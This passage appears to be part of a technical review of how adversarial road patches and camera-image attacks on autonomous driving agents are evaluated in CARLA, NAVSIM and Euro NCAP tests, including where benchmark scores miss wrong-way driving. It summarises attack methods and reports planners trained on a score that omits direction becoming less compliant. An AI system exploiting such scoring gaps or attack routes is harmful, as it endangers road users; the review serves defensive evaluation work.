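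Prevention rates thus depend heavily on the attack. Zhou and colleagues' figure doesn't apply to printed patches, because a patch can't adapt to traffic as malicious software can. But it suggests that the rates in Chen and colleagues' table could be lower against an attacker who planned for emergency braking.

Studies of attacks on driving systems have only recently included both a complete emergency braking system and a driver. Zhou and colleagues list nine earlier attacks, none of which was tested with both.

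### All the traffic goes the same way

Of the five factors in the example suite, Chen and colleagues varied the lead vehicle thoroughly and the driver's reaction time in a separate set of runs. In two scenarios, a vehicle moves into or out of a neighbouring lane. The road edge never changes, and every vehicle in all six scenarios drives in the same direction as the ego vehicle. The study combines more safety features than the trial with the simulated truck, but it doesn't include the truck.

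The gap is harder to fill afterwards because it counts lane departures and side collisions in one category. The 100% for the curvature attack could mean 120 harmless drifts, 120 sideswipes or any mixture. As Chen and colleagues describe them, four of the six scenarios have no vehicle in a neighbouring lane, so the second number in each cell for those scenarios probably means only that the car crossed a line, which is what the recorded-drive tests measured.

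Accidents in runs without an attack make the results for the other category harder to interpret. In scenario 4, half of the normal runs ended in an accident, so some of the collisions in the attacked runs would probably have happened anyway. When the independent AEB prevented all accidents from the distance attack, it also compensated for OpenPilot's own late braking. The researchers report the attacked runs only as totals over all six scenarios, so readers can't recalculate the results without scenario 4.

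A new version of this test would need an oncoming vehicle, an emergency brake that can respond to it, and separate counts for crossing the line, hitting a vehicle alongside, hitting an oncoming vehicle and leaving the road. The 50% prevention rate for a driver with an AEB might then be quite different, because a car that drifts 30 centimetres over the line and recovers would be counted separately from one that stops in front of a truck.

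## Route benchmarks for complete driving agents

A route benchmark sends a complete driving agent through a simulated town with junctions, traffic lights and other road users, and records every infraction. If a researcher places a patch on the route, the benchmark counts any collisions automatically.

### How the CARLA Leaderboard works

Wong and colleagues took their agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition that is a benchmark of this kind. Its routes run through towns, residential districts, countryside and freeways, in conditions that include rain, fog and darkness.

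The agent receives its route as a list of positions, each with an instruction such as "turn left at the intersection" or "continue in the current lane". Two positions can be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent must find its lane with its own sensors. In version 1.0, it can have up to four cameras, two radars and one laser scanner, plus satellite positioning and sensors that measure its own motion. In a separate track, it also gets a detailed map. Agents may not use the simulator's internal data on where everything is.

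A route ends early if the agent strays more than 30 metres from it, does nothing for 180 seconds or takes too long. The 30-metre limit is too wide to detect a typical lane departure, because the middle of the next lane is about three metres away. A collision does not end the route unless the agent gets stuck.

### The driving score

The main result is the driving score, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* define for each route as

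driving score = R × P

R is route completion, the percentage of the route that the agent covers. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction:

P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

Here p is the multiplier for one type of infraction and n is the number of times the agent commits it. Version 2.0 uses the same formula but adds a few types of infraction. Version 2.1 uses weights instead of multipliers.

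| Infraction | Multiplier in 1.0 and 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

An agent that completes its route and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. If it hits nothing but runs two stop signs, it scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64. A crash therefore lowers the score only slightly more than running two stop signs does.

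The multiplier also ignores the speed of the impact. A head-on collision with a truck at a closing speed of 40 metres a second lowers the score by the same factor as touching the car ahead in a queue. The Lane Safety Metric, by contrast, grades a lane error by the speed of the crash it could cause.

The overall score is the average over all routes. If an attack causes one vehicle collision on one of ten otherwise perfect routes, the average falls from 100 to 96. To find out what the attack did, a tester needs the list of infractions for that route.

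### The price of leaving the lane

CARLA has no fixed multiplier for leaving the lane. Its off-road rule takes the percentage of the route driven off-road out of the infraction penalty, so that the agent gains nothing from that distance. The results file lists these events as "outside_route_lanes", which suggests that the rule also covers driving in lanes that aren't part of the route.

Suppose a patch sends the car into the oncoming lane for two seconds at 45 mph, or about 40 metres, on a one-kilometre route. If the oncoming lane counts as outside the route, P falls to 0.96 and the agent scores 96. Running one stop sign would have lowered the score by five times as much. If the car hits a truck during those two seconds and still completes the route, the score is 100 × 0.96 × 0.6, or about 58.

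The 38-point difference between the two results comes entirely from the timing of the truck. At 600 oncoming vehicles an hour, the chance of an encounter in two seconds was about even, so two runs with the same patch could easily get very different scores. A tester would have to repeat the run many times or place the truck deliberately.

### A formula that rewarded stopping early

CARLA's developers changed the penalty formula in March 2025 because competitors had found that an agent could score higher by ending its route early. Every further infraction multiplied the penalty, so driving on could lose an agent more points than it gained.

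An agent that hits one vehicle in every quarter of its route has four collisions if it finishes, and scores 100 × 0.6⁴, or about 13. If it stops halfway, it has two collisions and scores 50 × 0.6² = 18.

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the weights add up instead:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where c is the weight for one type of infraction. The same agent now scores 26 if it finishes and 21 if it stops halfway, so it pays to keep going.

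This matters for attacks that make a car stop. Under the old formula, a patch that stopped this agent halfway would have raised its driving score from 13 to 18, so a tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that the patch improved the driving.

In version 2.1, a crash still lowers the score only slightly more than two missed stop signs do, to 59 compared with 67. CARLA's developers advise against comparing scores between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

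### Scenarios with oncoming traffic

Along each route, the Leaderboard stages situations based on a US government classification of events that precede crashes. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* include four with oncoming vehicles:

- **Unprotected left turn (02).** The agent turns left at a junction and has to yield to oncoming traffic.
- **Obstacle in the lane (12a).** A parked vehicle, an accident or a construction site blocks the lane, and the agent has to pass it through the oncoming lane.
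- **Slow hazard at the lane edge (14a).** Something slow blocks part of the lane, and the agent has to brake or manoeuvre around it beside oncoming traffic.
- **Vehicle invading the lane on a bend (15).** Oncoming vehicles cross into the agent's lane to avoid an obstacle, and it has to brake or move to the side.

The list does not specify a version, but it probably describes version 2.0 and later because it includes yielding to an emergency vehicle. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* penalise a failure to yield to one, while the 1.0 criteria do not. The list therefore can't be used to determine which of the four situations the 1.0 routes contain. Oncoming vehicles may also appear in the ordinary traffic of either version, outside any staged scenario.

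In scenario 12a, the car should leave its lane. Li and Jia describe a construction site so wide that the car has to leave its planned route completely, though temporarily. Counting every lane departure as a failure would penalise an agent for driving well here, so the tester has to check whether the agent waited for a gap in traffic.

According to CARLA's release notes, oncoming vehicles in Scenario 15 come partly into the ego vehicle's lane, and it has to move slightly off-centre to leave them space. The scenario doesn't alter the road surface. In another scenario, a crossing vehicle runs a red light. Both scenarios test whether an agent with undisturbed cameras can cope with other drivers' mistakes. In a road attack, the agent makes the mistake and the other drivers may be driving correctly, so a good result in one kind of test doesn't imply a good result in the other.

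The two could be combined by placing a patch just before the bend in scenario 15. The patch would pull the agent left when it has to move right, and the agent could hit the vehicle already there.

### Patches on two roads in Town 2

Wong and colleagues ran their attacks on Leaderboard 1.0 with the CARLA 0.9.10 simulator. They chose the agents TCP (2022), NEAT (2021) and Rails (2021). NEAT's network predicts waypoints, TCP's predicts both waypoints and commands, and Rails's outputs steering and throttle commands directly. The attacker knows the neural network in full but nothing about the rules and controllers around it.

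The researchers used two places in a simulated town, a straight road and a right-hand bend. All three agents drove through both without an infraction when there was no patch. The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and to make it drive straight on at the bend. Where traffic keeps right, the opposing lane is on the outside of a right-hand bend, so driving straight on would also take the car toward oncoming traffic.

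| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch, rules switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stops | Car stays in its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| NEAT | Car stops | Car stays in its lane | Car still makes the turn |
| Rails | Car stops | No result reported | No result reported |

The stopping attack depended on details of the simulation. A patch corrected for the simulator's lighting stopped TCP in all three repeats, while an uncorrected patch and random noise had no effect. The researchers also switched off lighting effects on the patches because simulated daylight bleached their colours, which can't be done for a printed patch exposed to sun and shade on a real road.

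The steering patches did mislead the networks. TCP's network aimed left on the straight road, but the agent sent no command to turn left. When the researchers switched off the rules that compare the car's direction with its next route target, the same patches made TCP commit a lane infraction.

NEAT resisted the patch even with its rules off, and Wong and colleagues think its controller was the likely reason. To check, they replaced the network's output with a constant false direction. Both cars stayed in their lanes with the rules on and left them with the rules off. NEAT's controller therefore follows a strong, steady error, and the patch probably produced one that was too weak or too brief.

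### The missing result for Rails

Rails does not receive the route targets that TCP and NEAT use to check their direction, and it has no waypoints for a separate controller to smooth out. If those two features protected the other agents, Rails should be the easiest of the three to steer out of its lane.

Wong and colleagues describe a patch meant to stop Rails but none meant to steer it, so the paper lacks the test that could have confirmed or counted against their explanation. The paper supports the claim that rules can prevent a steering attack, because switching them off changed what TCP did. It doesn't show how an agent without such rules would behave.

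The protection isn't complete for TCP either. An analysis of the Leaderboard's routes showed that its rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2. In the other locations, an attack might work unless something else prevents the error.

### No oncoming vehicle on record

Wong and colleagues mention no oncoming vehicle in either location and report no collision counts, so the lane infraction that TCP committed without its rules might have been a brief move into an empty lane or the start of a head-on crash.

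The rules steer the car toward its next route target without accounting for other vehicles. This keeps a misled car away from a truck in the opposing lane, but it could also steer a car back toward a parked van that the network had correctly planned to drive around. An earlier study cited by Wong and colleagues found that such rules can cause errors in ordinary driving.

Adding a truck would take little extra work, since the Leaderboard already records collisions with vehicles. The truck would have to arrive just as the patch takes effect, as in the simulated trial by Sato and colleagues. For each run, the tester could then record whether the car stayed in its lane, left it but missed the truck, or hit the truck.

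### From a fooled network to a different drive

Older work on attacks in CARLA used simpler agents. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2020) added markings to a simulated road to mislead a network, built for CARLA 0.8, that output driving commands directly. Wong and colleagues point out that later agents surround the network with controllers and position rules, so success against the old model is weak evidence that they are vulnerable.

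*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined a similar gap for attacks that hide stop signs from a camera. Well-known attacks had fooled the detectors in earlier studies, but none made the car break a traffic rule when the researchers tested the whole system. The researchers then designed an attack that accounted for how a car moves and how its driving system works, and it did cause violations.

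The second result is a reason to be cautious about the resistance of TCP and NEAT. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the position rules. An attacker who knew them could try to keep the error just within the limits they allow, and half a metre is enough to hit a passing truck on a narrow road. Wong and colleagues suggest that future studies assume such an attacker.

### Collisions without a lane departure

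In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list every infraction under attack separately, which makes their results unusually informative. They tested two agents from 2023, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic, using Leaderboard 1.0. Both agents combine cameras with lidar.

Their attacks disturb the camera image instead of the road. One imitates the blur that sound waves can cause in a camera's stabiliser, and another imitates the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference produces. The third adds faint digital changes that create ghost objects. The researchers disturbed every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, which is about twice a second. The disturbance continues along the whole route, whereas a road patch affects the car for only a few seconds, so the number of crashes per route can't be used to judge patches. The results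 are still useful for comparing ways of scoring an attack.

| | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 18 | 18 |
| Runs with at least one collision | 14 | 10 |
| Collisions in total | 51 | 13 |
| Red lights run | 4 | 12 |
| Runs with any driving outside the route's lanes | 2 | 1 |

In 21 of the 24 runs with a collision, the benchmark recorded no driving outside the lanes, so a test that counted only lane departures would have passed all 21.

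Average lateral deviation would have missed them too. In those 21 runs, the car's average distance from the lane centre was between 0.10 and 0.29 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for TransFuser and 0.14 metres for InterFuser without an attack. An average over a whole route can hide a short swerve.

### What the agents hit

Sahu and colleagues report the number of collisions in each run without saying what the agent hit. Because each type of collision has its own multiplier, the penalties make it possible to work this out. In one run with ghost objects, for example, TransFuser had three collisions and a penalty of 0.234. The only combination of three that gives this number is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.65, or two vehicles and one fixed object. The same calculation works for the other runs:

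| Object hit | 21 runs with no driving outside the lanes | 3 runs with some driving outside the lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | 38 | 11 |
| Fixed objects | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrians | 5 | 0 |

Nearly all the collisions with fixed objects happened in the three runs in which the car left its lanes, and all three ended with the car stuck. This fits with a car hitting roadside objects after it leaves its lanes. The 38 vehicles hit in the other runs were probably ahead of the agent or crossing at a junction, but the penalties don't indicate which way a vehicle was travelling, so none of the 49 vehicle collisions is a confirmed crash with oncoming traffic.

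The three runs also show how little the scoring penalises leaving the lane. Under continuous blur, InterFuser drove only about 104 metres, 45% of it outside its lane. This multiplied its penalty score by 0.55, a slightly larger reduction than for hitting one vehicle. TransFuser drove 3% of its distance outside the lanes, which lowered its penalty score by 3%, while its 11 collisions in the same run reduced the score to less than 0.006.

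Measuring the share of distance driven outside the lane can miss a departure completely. Under strong, continuous interference, TransFuser covered only 0.26% of the route, or about three metres. Its average deviation was 1.04 metres, and Sahu and colleagues say that it left its lane and got stuck against an obstacle. The infraction record for the same run shows no collision and no driving outside the lanes, so its penalty stayed at a perfect 1.0. The failure shows up in the low route completion and in a separate check that marks the agent as blocked.

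### One route and a lot of chance

Some of the differences in Sahu and colleagues' results are hard to attribute to the attacks. With weak interference in every fourth frame, TransFuser had four collisions and a driving score of 13, but with strong interference at the same interval, it had no infractions and scored 100. The researchers suggest that the position of the stripes in the image matters, and they also mention random variation in the simulation. A slightly different steering command changes where the car is a second later, which changes how the surrounding traffic behaves.

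InterFuser appeared to benefit from electromagnetic interference. Without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route and scored 74. In three of its attacked runs, it finished the route without an infraction and scored 100. Interference is not a plausible cause of better driving, so at least some of the variation must come from something else.

The paper gives one result for each setting, including one for each agent without an attack. The documentation for LEAD, a project on driving agents in CARLA, gives 5 to 7 points as a rough estimate of how much scores typically vary on a later version of the benchmark from which Sahu and colleagues took their route. That estimate is for the whole benchmark's score. The score on one route can vary much more, since a single vehicle collision takes 40 points off a perfect score.

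TransFuser collided in 14 runs with an attack and had one clean run without an attack, which suggests that the attack causes real harm. Ten or twenty more runs without an attack would show how often TransFuser crashes on this route anyway.

### A success rate that mixes three outcomes

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also changed camera images. They attacked TransFuser and a newer agent, SimLingo, which uses a language model to choose its path. In the open-loop part of the study, they altered recorded frames from CARLA and measured how far the planned path moved:

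| Agent and conditions | Average shift of the planned path | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, dense traffic at junctions | 3.7 m | 69% |
| TransFuser, highway | 4.9 m | 88% |
| SimLingo, daytime | 3.4 m | 87% |
| SimLingo, night | 3.0 m | 86% |

An attack counts as successful if it causes a collision, an off-road event or a lane deviation above a set limit. Because the success rate combines all three, an 87% rate could consist mostly of crashes or mostly of harmless deviations. For TransFuser, the rate was lower at busy junctions, where there is more to hit, than on the highway. The smaller average shift at junctions may explain the difference, but the combined rate doesn't show whether collisions were also less common there.

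These figures also describe the agent's planned path rather than the car's actual movement. A three-metre shift in the path in one frame has little effect on the car's position before the agent makes its next plan.

For the closed-loop tests, Zeng and colleagues used the measures of Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, which record collisions, off-road driving, deviation from the route, blocked cars and timeouts separately. They report that the attack substantially worsened both agents' driving in these tests too. They regard freezing as a less severe failure than leaving the road, but the driving score doesn't reflect this difference when both cars stop at the same point.

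Their off-road category counts departures from the drivable area. The oncoming lane is part of that area, so a car that crosses the centre line of an ordinary road is not counted as off-road. It also stays well within the Leaderboard's 30-metre limit for route deviation. If no vehicle comes the other way, a benchmark with only these categories might record no infraction.

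## How benchmark scores treat driving in the wrong direction

A car can drive along an empty oncoming lane without hitting anything. A benchmark can penalise this only if its score includes driving-direction compliance, which measures whether the car travels in the legal direction of the lane it is in. The first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives, calculates direction compliance but gives it no weight in the score.

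### How NAVSIM tests a plan

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) used a public collection of 120 hours of driving. In each test scene, a planner receives real camera images, optional laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a path for the next four seconds and gets no further images.

A simulated controller then steers the car along that path, using a simple motion model like the one in the recorded-drive tests. All other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the recording contains an oncoming truck, NAVSIM can register a collision with it.

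The test scenes are harder than ordinary driving. Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which a car would score above 0.8 just by keeping its speed and heading, and every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. The remaining test scenes, about 12,000, have many turns and few of the straight, free-flowing roads where lane centering is usually used.

### The PDM Score

Each plan receives a PDM Score between 0 and 1, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

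PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.
- **DAC (drivable-area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the road surface and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
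- **TTC** is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a set threshold, and 1 otherwise.
- **C (comfort)** is 1 if acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within limits.

NC and DAC are gates, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

A plan with a progress of 0.9 and full marks for everything else scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.958. It would score the same if it ran along the oncoming lane, made the same progress and met no other traffic, because no term depends on direction. Either way, it scores higher than the human drivers in the test recordings, who average 0.948.

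If the car narrowly misses an oncoming vehicle, the TTC term may drop to 0, which lowers the score to 0.542. If the benchmark records an at-fault collision with that vehicle, the score is 0. This penalty is harsher than the 40% penalty in the CARLA driving score, but it also ignores the speed of the impact.

### Which collisions count as at-fault

Dauner and colleagues exclude collisions that they do not consider the ego vehicle's fault, such as when it is standing still or another vehicle hits it from behind. Neither example covers a moving car that drives head-on into an oncoming truck, so that collision should count.

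The exclusions make sense for replayed traffic. A recorded car cannot brake for the ego vehicle ahead of it, so it would hit any planner that slowed more than the human driver had. Without an exclusion for these collisions, planners would score lower for driving carefully.

When road attacks are tested, the at-fault rules hide two kinds of harm. The collision gate stays at 1 if a patch makes the car brake for no reason and the car behind hits it, or if the attacked car swerves over the centre line, stops there and gets hit by an oncoming truck. Such a plan loses points for poor progress, and perhaps for time to collision, but a tester who reads only the collision rate would find nothing wrong. Dauner and colleagues list the at-fault rules among the parts they want to improve.

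### Matching plans on the right and wrong side

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested this gap with pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan followed the centre of the route, and the other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, in a lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers checked the direction of each lane on the map because some of the recordings come from Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

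The comparison included only pairs in which both plans passed the two gates, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres against traffic, but the mean scores differed by only 0.000019.

The formula guarantees a result close to zero because the pairs match on everything it includes. The pairs are useful because they show that a car can drive the wrong way in real test scenes and still pass every check. The 42 pairs don't show how often planners drive the wrong way. The distances are also short, since a car at 45 mph covers 8.80 metres in less than half a second.

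Zhu and colleagues then recalculated the scores with direction included. The wrong-way plans scored 0.797 lower on average when direction was a third gate, compared with 0.157 lower when it was a weighted term with a weight of 2 and 0.278 lower with a weight of 5. The 0.157 drop is puzzling, because adding a term with a weight of 2 to the existing 12 could lower a score by at most 2/14, or 0.143. Even so, a gate has a much larger effect than a weighted term.

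### Training on a score that omits direction

Developers also use the PDM Score to train planners. A planner typically begins with imitation learning, in which it copies human driving. In reinforcement learning, it then tries out plans and receives a reward for good ones, and that reward may be the PDM Score itself. Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after this step:

| Planner | PDM Score, before | PDM Score, after | Direction compliance, before | Direction compliance, after |
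|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| NoRD | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.946 | 0.963 |

Both ReCogDrive models improved their benchmark scores, although their direction scores fell. The smaller model's direction score fell by 0.013 over roughly 12,000 scenes, which is equivalent to about 160 more plans scoring zero on direction. The change for Qwen-Drive is too small to distinguish from chance.

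NoRD improved on both the PDM Score and direction compliance, so training on the score does not have to make compliance worse. But NoRD started much lower, and its compliance after training was still below that of both ReCogDrive models. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may limit how oddly it can drive, although nobody has tested that explanation.

The same thing can happen without training. TOAD, which searches for a higher-scoring path each time the planner makes a plan, uses a network to predict the candidates' scores. After one round of search on a set of difficult scenes, the candidate with the highest predicted score gained 0.008 on the real PDM Score, but its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's normal selection rule, which also penalises paths far from the planner's original proposal, kept compliance higher.

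None of these planners was under attack, but the results matter for evaluating road attacks because researchers may measure an attack's effect by the drop in PDM Score. If a patch sends the car into an empty oncoming lane at normal speed, the score barely drops.

### What version 2 repairs

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM's second version with an Extended PDM Score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a paper on a planner tested with it, gives the formula as

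Extended PDM Score = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × C + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC (driving-direction compliance) and TL (traffic-light compliance) are now gates. LK is lane keeping, and EC is extended comfort, which checks that consecutive plans lead to similar motion.

The direction gate's score depends on how far the car travels against traffic within any one second. The score is 1 for less than 2 metres, 0.5 for 2 to just under 6 metres, and 0 for 6 metres or more. A car driving against traffic at 45 mph reaches the 6-metre limit in 0.3 seconds, while one moving at less than 2 metres a second always scores 1.

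The plan from the earlier example, with a progress score of 0.9 and full marks on everything else, now scores 15.5/16, or 0.969, in its own lane. In the oncoming lane at 45 mph, it scores 0 whether or not there is oncoming traffic, which fixes the main fault of version 1.

The direction check may miss a car that only partly leaves its lane. Zhu and colleagues describe the check as following the car's position. If that means the position of the car's centre, a car in a 2.7-metre lane has to move 1.35 metres sideways before any distance counts as driving in the wrong direction. By the geometry used earlier, it would hit an oncoming car after moving 0.57 metres.

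The lane-keeping term covers part of that range. It drops to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds, which lowers the example plan's score from 0.969 to 0.844. The term does not penalise a swerve of a second and a half or a lasting error of 0.4 metres, although that error would be enough to scrape a passing truck on that narrow road.

Neither the direction gate nor the lane-keeping term counts positions inside an intersection. Tencent's stickers misled the Tesla inside an intersection, so version 2 would penalise such an error only after the car had entered the oncoming lane on the far side.

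Version 2 also has a filter based on the recorded human driver. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that if this driver broke one of the rules, the planner gets full marks for that rule in the same scene. This is fair when, for example, both have to use the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry. But an attacked car that drives into the oncoming lane for no good reason would also get full marks if the human driver had gone there. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide real failures.

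### Starting from a displaced position

Version 2 also has a second stage, in which each planner must plan again from positions the car could have reached. The benchmark provides artificial camera views from these positions, made in advance. A result counts more if its starting position is close to where the first plan ended. The benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages.

The second stage is relevant to road attacks because it puts the car in displaced positions, and an adversarial patch also leaves the car somewhere it should not be. Zhu and colleagues list results from both stages for four planners, and all four had lower direction compliance in the second. For the smaller ReCogDrive model before reinforcement learning, compliance fell from 0.984 to 0.823. The displaced positions are one likely cause, but the artificial images may also have contributed.

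In the full two-stage test, reinforcement learning did not clearly improve either ReCogDrive model. The smaller one scored 0.278 before and 0.270 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The direction gate can explain only part of this, because extended comfort fell far more, from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage. When Zhu and colleagues applied the extended formula to the plans from version 1, both models still scored higher after training. A direction gate therefore penalizes wrong-way driving, but a planner can still make up for the penalty in other scenes.

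### An attack study with separate outcome rates

*Off the Rails* reports separate outcome rates for attacks on four NAVSIM planners. It defines the wrong-way rate, labeled "WW" in its results tables, as the share of scenes with a driving-direction compliance violation.

All four planners choose from a fixed list of candidate paths by giving each a score. The digital attack makes faint changes to the front camera's picture, and assumes that the attacker can alter the camera feed. The other attack simulates a printed patch on a nearby vehicle, pasted into the recorded images. Neither changes the road's appearance, so the rates do not apply to adversarial road attacks. They do show how the outcomes can vary independently:

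| Planner | Collisions, digital attack | Wrong way, digital attack | Collisions, patch | Wrong way, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.2% → 22.6% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 1.96% → 1.15% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 0.6% → 42.2% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 0.62% → 0.64% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.3% → 33.7% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 0.11% → 0.28% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.3% → 4.1% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.33% → 0.35% |

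The patches were much weaker than the digital changes. One patch had to work on all suitable scenes of a drive, while the digital attack computed a new change for each scene. Patches raised the collision rate of every planner but hardly affected wrong-way driving, and for DiffusionDrive the wrong-way rate fell. One reason may be that every chosen scene had a vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead of the car to carry the patch, so a planner that misjudged the scene could hit that vehicle almost at once.

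An older attack, which the study used for comparison, had the opposite effect on GTRS-Dense. The collision rate fell from 7.9% to 7.5%, while the rate of leaving the road rose from 1.0% to 10.7% and wrong-way driving from 0.3% to 3.9%, so the attack would have seemed harmless if only collisions had been counted.

*Off the Rails* does not report how many wrong-way plans also collided or left the road. Version 1 of the PDM Score misses the plans that did neither. The paper's appendix prints a PDM Score formula with a weighted term for direction, but Dauner and colleagues give the formula without that term, as does *S2Planner* (2026), which cites the official scoring program. If *Off the Rails* used the official program, wrong-way driving did not by itself lower any of its scores.

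### What four seconds of replayed traffic cannot show

If both cars travel at 45 mph, an oncoming car that starts 200 metres away takes five seconds to reach the test car, and the test ends before then. In version 1, a plan that leaves the test car in the oncoming car's path can get the same score as a plan on an empty road.

Some collisions that NAVSIM records would not have happened in traffic, because replayed vehicles cannot brake to avoid them. The replay also leaves out indirect harm, such as an oncoming driver who swerves to avoid the test car and hits a cyclist.

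The fixed plan can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be on a real car. A real planner makes a new plan many times a second and may recover once the car has passed a patch, but in NAVSIM the car follows a bad plan for the full four seconds. However, a road patch moves a car out of its lane through errors that build up over many frames, which a single plan cannot reproduce. Dauner and colleagues say that a high PDM Score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommend also testing in simulators such as CARLA.

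Zhu and colleagues let planners replan every half second in 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. The car either was driven by a simulated controller that followed each plan as closely as possible or moved exactly as planned.

Reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive model's direction compliance from 0.93 to 0.99 with the controller, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.83 with exact movement. The same trained planner therefore looked better or worse at keeping to the correct side depending on how the simulator moved the car. The runs lasted only four seconds and used replayed traffic, so they do not show which result would hold on a real road.

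## Official tests with oncoming vehicles and records from public roads

Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, has a track test in which a laboratory steers a real car toward a soft dummy vehicle coming the other way. However, the lane markings in this test are correct, and lane centering is off.

### Euro NCAP's oncoming-vehicle test

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) assesses emergency lane keeping, a function that steers by itself when the car is about to drift off the road or into other traffic. The current version dates from July 2026 and covers four kinds of hazard outside the lane:

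| Hazard | Speed of the tested car | Speed of the hazard | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car | 50 to 100 km/h | Same as the tested car | No contact |
| Oncoming motorcycle | 50 to 100 km/h | Same as the tested car | A gap of more than 0.3 m |
| Overtaking car or motorcycle | 50 to 130 km/h | 10 km/h faster | No contact, or a gap of more than 0.3 m for a motorcycle |
| Road edge | 50 to 100 km/h | – | No more than 0.1 m beyond the edge |

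In the oncoming-car test, the tested car starts in a lane 3.5 to 3.7 metres wide, and a dummy car approaches in the next lane. A steering robot or a driver makes the tested car drift toward the centre line at 0.3 to 0.6 metres a second. The robot releases the wheel before emergency lane keeping is due to act, as if an inattentive driver were holding it loosely. The laboratory times the two vehicles so that they would collide if emergency lane keeping did not act.

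If the system still hasn't intervened 0.8 seconds before impact, the laboratory can count the run as a failure and steer the car away. At that point, two vehicles each travelling at 100 km/h are about 44 metres apart. A failed run doesn't have to end in a crash, so the test is much easier to repeat than a trial with a real truck.

The protocol specifies a "90% impact location". The percentage is a position across the width of the tested car, and the vehicles overlap by only about a tenth of that width. According to Euro NCAP's companion bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the tested car has to move 0.644 metres past the line for a 100% location, where the two sides would just touch, and 0.824 metres for 90%. The overlap at 90% is therefore 18 centimetres, almost the same as in the truck collision that Sato and colleagues simulated.

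The bulletin also gives the time from crossing the line to the impact:

| Sideways speed | Time from line to impact | Distance between vehicles at the line, both at 50 km/h | Same distance, both at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 2.75 s | 76 m | 153 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 2.06 s | 57 m | 114 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.65 s | 46 m | 92 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.37 s | 38 m | 76 m |

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react after the car crosses the line would be too late in every row except the first, where they would barely have time to steer. The test is therefore a good check of whether the car can avoid an oncoming vehicle without the driver's help.

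The drift speeds in the official tests match those of some road attacks but not the fastest ones. In the simulated truck scene, the car drifted sideways at an average of 0.4 metres a second before the impact. A car that reaches the line of a 3.6-metre lane in 0.9 seconds has averaged 0.8 metres a second and is probably moving faster than that when it gets there.

The wide test lanes also leave more time before a collision than a narrow road would. In 2.7-metre lanes, a car drifting at 0.6 metres a second would touch an oncoming car just under half a second after reaching the line, compared with 1.37 seconds on the test track.

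### Correct markings and no lane centering

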